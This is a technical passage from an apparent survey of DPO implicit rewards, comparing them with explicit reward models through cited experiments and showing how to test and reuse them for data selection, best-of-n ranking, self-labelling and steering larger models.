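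These results are hard to transfer to a DPO model with an unknown reward. The researchers compared non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the earlier one, so they already knew which quality to look for. DPO preferences usually combine many qualities, such as accuracy, tone and length, and an outsider doesn't know how much each one counted. Someone with only the final weights also can't generate the earlier model's outputs. In the simple test, leaving out the toxic examples lowered precision from about 0.74 to 0.64, so the final model's text alone still carried some information, at least where the reward concerned a single, obvious quality.

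A reward model trained this way must also score text that was not in its training data. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length and that even small changes in wording produce new cases. A reward that separates two models' typical outputs may therefore be unreliable on a third model's responses.

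One version of this approach would recover the DPO reward in theory. It trains a classifier with the usual logistic loss to tell whether the DPO policy or its true reference model wrote a response, using equal numbers of unfiltered responses from each model to the same prompts. The best possible classifier gives each response a score of log(π/π_ref), which is the implicit reward without the factor β. A real classifier would only approximate this score, and it would need many samples to measure small differences between long responses. But the method needs only text from the reference model, not its weights, so published preference pairs written by the SFT checkpoint could provide the reference samples.

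## Testing whether the recovered reward ranks responses well

People use a substitute reference model to reproduce the implicit reward that the true reference would give. Even a perfect reconstruction will rank responses badly if the original reward does, so it makes sense to test first how well the implicit reward ranks responses when both the trained model and its true reference are known. Rafailov and colleagues left this question open in the DPO paper. Their early results suggested that DPO policies generalise about as well as PPO policies, but they called for a more comprehensive study.

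### Training both kinds of reward on the same data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same starting models on the same preference pairs. The three training datasets were UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 judged the pairs, and Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, where people did. They tested each reward model on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on five other datasets, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

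| Starting model | Training data | Same dataset: implicit | Same dataset: explicit | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Arena | 74.6% | 75.3% | 59.2% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8% | 77.5% | 62.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 7B | Arena | 81.2% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
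| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9% | 82.5% | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Arena | 81.1% | 78.8% | 62.6% | 64.6% |
| Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7% | 81.6% | 66.4% | 69.2% |

Implicit and explicit rewards perform about equally well on pairs from the training dataset, averaging 76.7% and 76.6% respectively. On the other datasets, the explicit reward model is ahead in all nine comparisons, by 2.8 points on average. Some of these leads are small compared with the variation between seeds, particularly for Gemma 7B trained on Arena, but such a consistent lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

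Checking a reward only on pairs like those in its training data can give a misleading result. In the row for Gemma 7B and HH-RLHF, the implicit reward was 3.6 points ahead on such pairs and 2.0 points behind on all others.

The paper's abstract reports a mean loss of 3% and a maximum of 7%, but the largest gap in the table above is 4.9 points. The closest match to the maximum is in a separate test on RewardBench, where Gemma 2B trained on HH-RLHF reached 61.6% with the implicit reward and 68.5% with the explicit one. However, when the training data came from Arena, the implicit reward scored higher in that test, at 60.1% compared with 56.3%.

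A new dataset usually changes both the prompts and the responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on responses that two versions of Llama 3 8B gave to its held-out prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The explicit reward model did better in both cases. The second result is more worrying for someone with a recovered reward, because they will nearly always want to score responses from another model.

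A three-point gap can matter in practice. The researchers used each reward to label fresh responses for two more rounds of DPO. The model trained with the explicit reward then had a length-corrected win rate of 13.9% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, compared with 11.1% for the model trained with the implicit reward and 10.1% before these rounds.

### Why the implicit reward depends on exact wording

Razin and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap by working out how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of some other response. An explicit reward model computes r = u · h(x, y). Here h is the hidden representation, a list of numbers with which the network summarises the prompt and response, and u is a list of learned weights. If h stays fixed and only u changes, a training step changes the reward of a new response ȳ to a prompt x̄ in proportion to

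h(x̄, ȳ) · (h(x, chosen) − h(x, rejected))

This formula depends on the response's words only through h. Hidden representations tend to capture meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response usually has a similar h, and its reward rises too.

The corresponding formula for the implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from the training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two tokens' contexts by a coefficient. The coefficient is positive if the tokens are the same and can be negative if they differ. A negative coefficient is most likely when each token would have been plausible in the other's place, as with synonyms.

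Suppose, for example, that after "The answer is", the reference model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "certainly" 30%. If DPO raises "yes" to 80%, "certainly" can have at most 20%, so its log-ratio is at most log(0.2/0.3), or about −0.41. Training has therefore lowered the reward of a word that means the same as the chosen one. Conversely, when DPO lowers the probability of a rejected "no", it frees probability for "nope".

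The researchers prove an extreme version of this result for single-token responses, again with fixed hidden representations. Training on a pair of these responses changes the output weights of only those two tokens. Any two tokens that never appeared in training therefore keep equal implicit rewards, which counts as 50% accuracy. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if the hidden representations separate good answers from bad ones. Real responses are longer and real training changes the hidden representations, so the theorem shows a tendency but not its size.

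To test the prediction, the researchers took 120 prompts from the Persona dataset, each asking whether the model agrees with a statement, and used 80 of them for training. They wrote four responses that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagreed, such as "My judgement: never". The chosen response was always one that agreed. They trained both kinds of reward model from four small language models, then tested them on new wordings such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

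The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked every pair with the original wordings correctly. On the new wordings, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time, on both training and test prompts. A model that had learned nothing about the new words would score near 50%, so the implicit models had learned to rank them backwards, as the arithmetic for "certainly" and "nope" suggests. But training on eight short phrases for 50 passes through the data is about as favourable to this failure as training can be, so the test is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how often it matters.

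### Chat and mathematics experiments

The same researchers ran a more realistic experiment with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They trained both kinds of reward on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and, separately, on 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. They used GPT-4.1 to rewrite the UltraFeedback test responses with as little overlap in wording as possible, and also to translate them into French and Spanish. The table gives average ranking accuracy over the six models and three seeds.

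| Test pairs | Trained on UltraFeedback: implicit | Trained on UltraFeedback: explicit | Trained on RewardMATH: implicit | Trained on RewardMATH: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 64.6% | 75.2% | 47.5% | 48.7% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 57.9% | 68.7% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 61.6% | 64.5% | 47.5% | 48.4% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 61.2% | 66.2% | 46.2% | 48.5% |
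| RewardMATH | 59.3% | 59.4% | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 73.7% | 51.3% | 51.5% | 98.8% |
| RewardBench code | 83.0% | 75.4% | 74.0% | 60.4% |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward model scored higher than the implicit reward on the original and paraphrased test pairs in all 18 combinations of model and seed. Its lead was already more than ten points on ordinary held-out pairs. Paraphrasing lowered both scores by similar amounts, 6.7 points for the implicit reward and 6.5 for the explicit one. Translation into French lowered the explicit reward model's score more than the implicit reward's.

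Razin and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary test responses also express familiar kinds of content in new words. That fits their theory, but these figures would look much the same if the implicit reward had learned less from 2,000 pairs. When Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, the explicit reward model led by at most 2.7 points on that dataset. The two studies also used different models, values of β and numbers of training passes, but a released DPO model trained on a large dataset may still have a smaller deficit than this table suggests.

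The mathematics results are better evidence for the wording explanation. After training on RewardMATH, the implicit and explicit rewards both scored about 97% on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the implicit reward fell to 51.5%, while the explicit one rose to 98.8%. Such a high score after training on 1,000 pairs may mean that the two datasets share some cue in how correct solutions are written. If so, the implicit reward failed to generalize even with that shared cue.

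The implicit reward often outperformed the explicit reward model when the subject changed as well as the wording. When trained on chat, it scored 7.6 points higher on code and 22.4 points higher on RewardBench mathematics. When trained on mathematics, it scored 13.6 points higher on code. The researchers leave the cause to future work.

Two experiments ruled out some explanations for the implicit reward's weakness. An explicit reward model reads the hidden representation at the end of the response, whereas the implicit reward depends on every position. Averaging the explicit model's representations over all positions left the pattern unchanged. Training an implicit reward without a reference model also left it unchanged. This second result doesn't mean one can drop the reference model from an ordinary DPO reward, because the implicit reward in this experiment was trained with the log-probability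 alone as its score.

### Can a model judge answers it cannot write?

Another explanation for the gap is that DPO trains the model on a harder task. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that writing a good answer is generally harder than telling a good one from a bad one. An explicit reward model only has to tell them apart, but a DPO-trained model must also generate text. If the implicit reward could identify good answers only when its policy could produce them, it would rank responses to difficult tasks poorly.

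Razin and colleagues show that the last step doesn't follow. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct response at least δ higher than every incorrect one even if the total probability of correct responses rises by a factor of no more than exp(δ/β) over the reference model. With δ at 0.5 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 148. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the policy can rank every pair correctly and still need several billion attempts to produce one.

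They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. Each prompt described a graph with ten points, the chosen response was a valid route, and the rejected response was an invalid one. After Pythia 1B was trained on 1,000 such pairs, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. Given one attempt at each training and test graph, the policy behind the implicit reward produced no valid routes.

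The difference of 1.3 points is two or three of the 200 test graphs, too few to show that the implicit reward is better. The result still shows that a policy can be useless at a task and supply an accurate reward for it. *Empirical Studies* also claims that DPO needs a larger model to fit its objective well, but an experiment in which a model fits a narrow synthetic task perfectly can't settle that.

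### Results for released models

A person with a released DPO model can't control its training data, so comparisons between released models are closer to their situation, but harder to interpret. On RewardBench's tests from older preference datasets, described earlier, Tülu 2 DPO 70B trailed the best explicit reward model by more than 20 points. The controlled experiments suggest that most of this gap has little to do with the kind of reward. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback and tested it on two older datasets, HH-RLHF and a collection of summaries. The implicit reward scored 56.8% and 60.6%, and the explicit one 58.0% and 62.5%. Both did poorly, and they differed by less than two points on each dataset. Explicit reward models that do well on older datasets may have trained on similar data.

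The same difficulty arises with RMGAP, a 2026 benchmark from Zhou and Li. The best explicit reward model on it, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, led the Tülu 3 DPO model by 14.6 points, but the two come from different developers and were trained on different data. The Tülu 3 family's own explicit reward model is a closer comparison because it has the same underlying model as the DPO version, and it led by 7.3 points. Even this pair may differ in training data and settings.

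The benchmark is unusual in that all four responses to a question are acceptable, and one is correct only because its style suits the prompt. For example, a prompt might ask for a legal definition of armed robbery for a court document, or for an explanation for teenagers. A reward trained on general quality could judge that quality well and still miss such requests. The pairs' labels also don't come from people expressing their own preferences.

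RMGAP also shows that a ranking accuracy slightly above chance is of little use for picking one response from several. The Tülu 3 DPO model ranked the right response first out of four in 31.1% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. The Tülu 3 explicit reward model did so in 39.3% of cases and the Skywork model in 49.2%.

The endogenous reward from the previous section, computed from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone, scored 61.3% on the same benchmark, higher than either DPO model with its reference. Zhou and Li used a version in which each token counts 7% less than the one before it, so the reward mostly reflects how a response begins. Someone who tried several ways to reconstruct a DPO reward and kept the most accurate one could easily end up with a reward like this, which has no connection to the Tülu 3 preference data.

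### Why RM-Bench points the other way

In RM-Bench, DPO models used with their reference model beat explicit reward models trained on the same datasets by 2.0 to 5.3 points. This appears to directly contradict the findings of Lin and colleagues, who also held the training data constant.

The choice of test pairs probably explains part of the disagreement. RM-Bench covers code and mathematics as well as chat, whereas the models' preference data were mostly about chat and general questions. This resembles the change of subject under which Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards did as well as explicit reward models or better. Sensitivity to particular tokens may even help when two responses differ importantly only in one wrong number or operator, though nobody has tested this directly.

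The amount of training data may also matter. After training on UltraFeedback, Lin and colleagues' explicit reward model scored 83.0% on RewardBench's Reasoning section, which consists of code and mathematics, and the implicit one scored 71.7%. Razin and colleagues found the opposite on samples from the same section with 2,000 training pairs, where the explicit reward averaged about 63% across the two subjects and the implicit one about 78%. The explicit reward model seems to have gained much more from the larger dataset, although the starting models also differed. If so, implicit rewards might look best on unfamiliar subjects when preference data are scarce. The amount of data can't fully explain the RM-Bench results, however, because two of the four training sets used there, HH-RLHF and Nectar, are large.

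Differences in training could also explain the result. Razin and colleagues checked that both kinds of reward fitted their training pairs about equally well, and Lin and colleagues tuned the settings for each kind separately. RM-Bench tested Tülu 2.5 models that had already been trained for another purpose, so one kind may have had better settings. All of these scores also lie between 52% and 62%, so both kinds of reward fail on a large share of the pairs, and a different mix of styles or subjects could reverse the order.

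These studies suggest that an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs will probably rank chat responses a few percentage points more accurately than the implicit reward when the responses differ from the training data. On code and mathematics, the implicit reward could be much better or much worse than the explicit model. These results can't replace testing the implicit reward on the particular model and task.

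### An acceptance test

The test should use preference pairs from the intended application. If the reward will be used to choose between answers from a company's support assistant, the pairs should contain that assistant's answers to real customer questions, labelled by people who know what a good answer is. They should not include pairs from the DPO training data or near copies of them. Having a second person label a sample of perhaps 100 pairs also helps. If the two people agree on only 75%, a ranking accuracy of 70% is close to the best one can expect.

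Suppose the implicit reward ranks 350 of 500 pairs correctly, or 70%. The standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 0.020, so a 95% confidence interval of ±1.96 standard errors runs from roughly 66% to 74%. This assumes the pairs are independent. If several pairs share a prompt, the interval should come from resampling whole prompts, and it will usually be wider.

Counting the pairs on which two rewards disagree is a better way to compare them than checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose an explicit reward model ranks 365 of the same 500 pairs correctly. The two rewards disagree on 95 pairs, of which the explicit reward ranks 55 correctly and the implicit one 40. The explicit reward leads by 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to 6.8. Five hundred pairs are too few to establish a difference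 as small as the average that Lin and colleagues found. At this rate of disagreement, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 1,650 pairs.

#### Length

The simplest competitor is a rule that always picks the longer response. If people chose the longer one in 310 of the 500 pairs, this rule scores 62% without reading a word. The 70% from the implicit reward should then be split by length:

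| Pairs | Number | Ranked correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response is longer | 310 | 264 | 85% |
| Chosen response is shorter | 190 | 86 | 45% |
| All | 500 | 350 | 70% |

In this example, the reward does worse than guessing when the better response is shorter. The reward may still reflect quality to some extent, but length has a large influence on it. Pairs whose lengths differ by less than, say, 10% give a cleaner measure of how well it tracks quality apart from length. With only 80 such pairs, the confidence interval extends about ten points in each direction, so collecting extra ones from the start is worthwhile.

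#### Wording

The method of Razin and colleagues is easy to copy. A language model rewrites both responses in each pair, with instructions to keep the meaning and avoid the original words. If it rewrote only one, its style could affect the comparison. The rewrites also need checking, since one in the researchers' sample of 40 had changed the meaning and an automatic check flagged 9 of 400. The rewriter may also correct a mistake that had made a response worse, so that the old label no longer applies.

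A pair can stay in the right order while the gap between its rewards shrinks, so accuracy alone can miss a loss of confidence. *Reward Auditor* describes a test for this loss. For each pair, the user computes the confidence σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) before and after the rewrite and takes the difference. The effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A permutation test randomly flips the signs of the differences many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a drop as large. The reward fails only if the drop is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a limit the user chose for the application.

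The second condition is needed because even a trivial drop becomes statistically significant with enough data. If confidence falls by 0.04 on average with a standard deviation of 0.25, the effect size is only 0.16, but with 500 pairs the drop is 3.6 standard errors from zero. *Reward Auditor* covers ten kinds of change, including typing errors in the prompt and different response styles, and corrects for the false alarms from running many tests.

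For an implicit reward, this calculation depends on β, even though ranking accuracy does not. Suppose a rewrite reduces the log-ratio gap between two responses from 20 to 10. With β at 0.1, confidence falls from 88% to 73%. With β at 1, it stays above 99.99%, so the drop is too small to notice. If the training value is unknown, it is reasonable to use the β that makes the predicted confidences match the observed accuracy on a separate set of labelled pairs.

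#### Candidate reference models

If the true reference model is uncertain, the test should be repeated with each plausible candidate. The choice of candidate matters less if the resulting rewards rank nearly all pairs the same way, but if they often disagree, the reward depends on a guess about the reference. The test should also rank responses by the policy's log-probability alone and by each candidate's log-probability alone, as controls. If the ratio does no better than these controls, the test has not shown an advantage to using it for this task.

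Someone who only needs good rankings can pick the candidate reference model with the highest accuracy, as long as they choose it on one set of pairs and report its accuracy on another. Trying ten candidates on the same 500 pairs and reporting the best result would overstate that candidate's accuracy. The most accurate candidate also isn't necessarily the true reference model, since using a base model as the reference can give high accuracy by including the effects of SFT in the reward.

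#### An explicit reward model to beat

The last comparison is with a small explicit reward model, either an existing one or one trained for the purpose. Lin and colleagues report that training a 2-billion-parameter reward model on about 100,000 pairs took around 12 hours on one A100 GPU, and a 7-billion-parameter model took 36. Another option is to ask a language model whether a response is good and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, models trained to answer this way were much more robust to changes of wording than implicit rewards were.

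An explicit reward model also takes less computation to run. Scoring a response with an 8-billion-parameter policy and its reference model takes about eight times as much computation as scoring it with a 2-billion-parameter reward model. If the implicit reward isn't clearly more accurate on the user's own preference pairs, the small explicit model is the better choice for ranking. A user who wants to know what the DPO stage rewarded still needs the implicit reward, even if it ranks responses badly.

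## Using the recovered reward in another system

An implicit reward that ranks held-out pairs well can replace an explicit reward model for many purposes, but errors in the reward do much more harm in some uses than in others. A wrong score wastes an example when someone uses the reward to choose training data, but a model trained against the reward can learn to produce responses whose scores are too high.

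### Choosing which preference pairs to train on

Public preference datasets can contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, and training on all of them takes time. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use a DPO policy and its reference model to select a small subset. For each pair, they subtract the rejected response's implicit reward from the chosen one's, and they keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap. They then train a different model on these pairs. That model can have its own architecture and tokeniser because it is trained only on the text of the pairs.

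In the main experiments, the researchers selected pairs using a public DPO-trained Llama 3 model and its SFT checkpoint. They used these pairs to train an explicit reward model from Gemma 2 2B, which they tested on RewardBench. They also used the pairs to run DPO on the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint, and measured the resulting model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Reward model: selected 10% | Reward model: random 10% | Reward model: all pairs | DPO: selected 10% | DPO: random 10% | DPO: all pairs |
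|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Training on the selected pairs beat training on a random tenth of the data in all eight comparisons. DPO did about as well on the selected pairs as on the full dataset, or better. Reward models did better with all the pairs on three of the four datasets, and selection lowered their Reasoning score every time, by 22 points on Skywork. Selection saved a moderate amount of time. On Skywork, scoring, selecting and running DPO took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for DPO on the full dataset.

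Qi and colleagues attribute the result to the DPO gradient, which gives more weight to pairs with a small gap. But that weight depends on the gap under the model being trained, and every pair has a gap of zero at the start of DPO. The explanation works only if pairs that are hard for the selecting model are also hard for the model being trained.

The method sorts pairs by the signed gap, so those that the selecting model ranks opposite to their labels come first. If the model agrees with the labels on 80% of pairs, it disagrees with them on every pair in the lowest tenth. Some of these pairs will usefully correct the model's errors and others will be mislabelled, so it is sensible to read a sample before using the method on noisy data.

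This use seems to work with a substitute reference. The researchers repeated the Skywork selection with the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B as the policy and the pretrained version as the reference, so the log-ratio reflected all training after pretraining. The resulting reward model reached 74.9%, about one point less than with the Llama pair and three points more than with random selection. The experiment used only one dataset, but it tests a base model as the reference fairly directly.

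### Picking the best of several answers

A model writes, say, sixteen answers to a question. The DPO policy and its reference model score each one, and the user keeps the answer with the highest implicit reward. Any model can write the answers. If its tokeniser differs from that of the scoring models, the user formats the finished text with the scoring models' chat template and retokenises it with their tokeniser.

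Picking the best of n answers can make any particular answer at most n times more likely, however wrong its score is. In the worked example, DPO made response A about 3,000 times more likely. Picking the best of sixteen is therefore mild optimisation, which limits the damage an error in the reward can do.

Chen and colleagues tested how well the implicit reward ranks a model's own responses. They took 500 pairs of responses sampled from Zephyr 7B β and had GPT-4o choose the better one in each. The implicit reward, computed from Zephyr and its public SFT checkpoint, agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs. An explicit reward model trained from the same checkpoint on the same preference data agreed on 62.4%, and another trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6%.

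This result looks better for the implicit reward than those of the controlled comparisons in the previous section, but the choice of pairs probably helped. The 500 pairs came from a dataset the researchers had built by keeping the two responses out of sixteen with the highest and lowest length-corrected implicit reward. The implicit reward therefore separated these pairs clearly, while the explicit models may have scored the two responses similarly in many of them. Pairs drawn at random from the sixteen responses would make a fairer test.

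### Labelling new pairs for the same model

The dataset came from DICE, the method that Chen and colleagues designed to improve a DPO model with its own implicit reward. Each round has five steps:

1. Sample sixteen responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Compute each response's implicit reward, using the policy from one round earlier as the reference, and subtract a penalty for every character.
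3. Mark the response with the highest score as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected.
4. Mix these pairs with some of the original preference data.
5. Run DPO on the mixture, starting from the current policy and using it as the reference model.

A search finds the penalty that gives chosen and rejected responses about the same average length. In the first round with Zephyr, this almost eliminated the length gap described earlier, leaving chosen responses 21 characters shorter on average than rejected ones. The next table shows why the correction matters, using results after one round on new pairs without any original data. Zephyr's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7% before the round.

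| Penalty per character | Win rate | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 2,570 characters |
| 0.023 (found by the search) | 18.9% | 2,109 characters |
| 0.046 | 14.4% | 876 characters |

Without the penalty, the round gained almost nothing. Doubling the penalty made the responses much shorter and lost most of the gain.

Two full rounds with the mixed data raised Zephyr's win rate to 20.7%, and raised the win rate of a DPO model based on Llama 3 8B from 18.2% to 27.6%. Two more rounds of DPO on the original pairs instead lowered Zephyr's win rate to 5.0%, and two rounds with Zephyr itself prompted to grade the responses gave 14.1%. The researchers chose β for each method by its AlpacaEval 2 score, so these figures may be somewhat inflated, but scores on a different benchmark, Arena-Hard, also rose. They saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

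DICE is good evidence that the implicit reward can label useful training data, but weaker evidence that this reward is the best labeller available, since Lin and colleagues got a better model from explicit rewards in a similar experiment.

Someone without the original reference model would need a substitute only in the first round, because from the second round onwards the reward compares two policies they already have. Any errors from the substitute can still affect later rounds, because the first round turns them into training data and the second round's reward compares the policy trained on that data with its predecessor. Missing preference data may matter less, since leaving the original pairs out of Zephyr's first round changed the win rate only from 19.0% to 18.9%.

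### Training a larger model

The implicit reward of a small DPO model can also serve as the reward for a larger one. Suppose we want to maximise it while keeping a strong model close to its starting point. By the same algebra as in DPO, the best policy is

π_target(y|x) ∝ π_strong(y|x) · (π_DPO(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^(1/γ)

Here π_strong is the strong model before this training, and γ is the strength of the new KL penalty divided by the β of the small model's DPO run. When γ is 1, training should change the strong model's log-probabilities by as much as DPO changed the small model's, apart from a constant for each prompt. When γ is 0.5, it should change them by twice as much.

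Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, train the strong model towards this target with a squared error. For a response y, the loss is

(1/|y|) · (γ log(π_θ(y|x) / π_strong(y|x)) − log(π_DPO(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)))²

where π_θ is the strong model in training and |y| is the length of the response. If the small model's log-ratio for a response is 8 and γ is 0.5, the loss is zero when the strong model's log-ratio is 16. The method needs only one response per prompt, and the researchers report that even rejected responses work.

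The loss leaves out the constant for each prompt. Without it, the strong model generally can't reach zero loss on every possible response at once, because its probabilities must add up to one. The omission also makes the absolute level of the log-ratio matter. If DPO lowered the small model's probability of a good response, this loss trains the strong model to lower its own probability too.

The researchers trained Qwen2 1.5B models with DPO on UltraFeedback, so they had the checkpoints from before and after DPO. They then used each pair to train a matching Qwen2 7B model.

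| 7B starting model | Test | Before | After DPO | After training on the small pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base with SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 11.5% | 14.1% | 26.8% |
| Base with SFT | Arena-Hard | 5.3% | 10.7% | 29.0% |
| Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.7% | 32.1% | 47.0% |
| Instruct | Arena-Hard | 39.7% | 39.3% | 49.6% |

Scores on five knowledge and mathematics tests stayed about the same or rose slightly on average, so the Instruct model doesn't seem to have lost other abilities.

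The gains are much larger than those of the small models. DPO raised the 1.5B Instruct model only from 2.4% to 4.0% on Arena-Hard. Zhu and colleagues say their study doesn't explain this amplification. The choice of γ may account for some of it. In a separate dialogue experiment they used γ = 0.1, which sets the target change in log-probability at ten times the small model's. The DPO baseline may also be weak, since they describe DPO as hard to tune and it hardly improved the 7B Instruct model.

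One result makes it less certain that the strong model is learning preferences. A 0.5B pair still raised the 7B Instruct model to 45.0% on Arena-Hard, even though DPO had not improved the small model at all. The small model may have learned which responses people prefer but been too weak to produce them. The judge may also have favored a change in style that has little to do with the preference data.

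For the small pair, the researchers used Qwen2 1.5B Instruct with its base model as the substitute reference, and the pretrained 7B model improved only from 7.7% to 9.3% on Arena-Hard. The 7B model had not been through SFT, which the researchers think explains the small gain, so the effect of the substitute reference is hard to isolate. In a toy task that rewarded summaries of a certain length, the base model worked well as the reference. The researchers didn't test models with different architectures.

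### Steering another model while it writes

The same target can guide a large model without training it. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call this emulated fine-tuning. They set γ to 1 and apply the formula to one token at a time:

π(y_k | x, y_<k) ∝ π_large(y_k | x, y_<k) · π_tuned(y_k | x, y_<k) / π_ref(y_k | x, y_<k)

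At each step, all three models compute next-token probabilities from the text so far. The method multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the small tuned model's probability to its reference's, then rescales the results to add up to one. This avoids a sum over all possible responses, but it is an approximation unless the large model and the small reference model are identical. Otherwise, the choice of token can also change the total weight that the full-response formula gives to the possible continuations, which the step-by-step version ignores.

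One of the researchers' examples is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model understands that the answer should be a place but doesn't know which. The large pretrained model knows the facts but may give his year of birth instead. With made-up probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Next word | Large base model | Small reference | Small tuned model | Ratio | Steered large model |
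|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 60% | 40% | 4% | 0.1 | 9% |
| Paris | 36% | 30% | 48% | 1.6 | 82% |
| New York | 4% | 30% | 48% | 1.6 | 9% |

The ratio removes most of the year's probability, and the large model's own knowledge decides between the two cities.

Mitchell and colleagues tested models from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, with GPT-4 as the judge. Steering a large base model with a pair of small models closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned one. Helpfulness depended more on the size of the tuned model. Each token takes one pass through the large model and two through small ones, so the extra computation is modest if the small models are much smaller.

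*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) adds the difference between the small models' logits to the large model's logits. Converting the result to probabilities gives the same distribution as the formula above. The next table shows the paper's results for Llama 2 70B. The small tuned model is Llama 2 7B Chat for the first two tests and a version of Code Llama 7B for the last two.

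| Test | Small tuned model | 70B base | 70B steered | 70B tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (instructions) | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| GSM (arithmetic) | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| CodexEval (code) | 68.9% | 62.0% | 70.7% | 89.2% |
| DS-1000 (code) | 53.6% | 43.9% | 50.6% | 67.6% |

Across five measures of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and safety, steering closed an average of 88% of the gap between the 70B base and chat models, but it closed only about half the gap on arithmetic. On code, steering the 70B model did little better than using the small code model alone in one test and worse in the other, while steering the 13B model did worse in both. Liu and colleagues suspect that larger-scale general pretraining adds little once a model has been tuned for a particular field.

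#### Which reference model to use for steering

Neither study used DPO-trained models. Llama 2 Chat, for example, had been through SFT and RLHF, and the reference was the pretrained model. This was the right reference because the large model was also pretrained and needed everything the later training had added.

In steering, the small reference model should be at the same stage of training as the large model. A final DPO model and its public base model can therefore steer a large pretrained model without the missing SFT checkpoint. If the large model has already had SFT, using the small base model as the reference would add the effects of SFT a second time. The small SFT checkpoint is the better reference in that case, and it is also needed to transfer only what DPO changed. These recommendations follow from the formula, but the experiments above tested only the steering of a pretrained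 model with a base model as the reference.

#### When the tokenisers differ

Token-level steering normally requires a shared vocabulary. If the large model has a single token for "unhelpful" but the small models split it into "un" and "helpful", the small models give no logit for the large model's token, so there is nothing to add to the large model's logit. Finished responses don't have this problem because each model can process the same text with its own tokenizer.

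One solution is to work with smaller units that all models share. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) converts predictions over tokens into predictions over bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text. The paper used OLMo 2 1B Instruct and its base model, OLMo 2 1B, to steer Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different tokeniser. The steered model consistently outperformed both the Llama base model and OLMo 2 1B Instruct. As in the earlier experiments, the two small models differ by all of the post-training, so the result doesn't show how well a DPO reward alone would transfer.

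The recovered reward may also work for scoring passages instead of single tokens. Zhu and colleagues mention weak-to-strong search, a 2024 method by Zhou and colleagues that guides a frozen large model with the log-probability difference between a small tuned model and its untuned version. A search that compares passages could convert each one into the small models' tokens, but each passage would have to end where every tokeniser can end a token.

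### Rewarding each token in reinforcement learning

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model scores only the finished response. Pan and colleagues point out that every token before the last then has a reward of zero, which makes credit assignment hard. The implicit reward's token scores could provide rewards for those earlier tokens.

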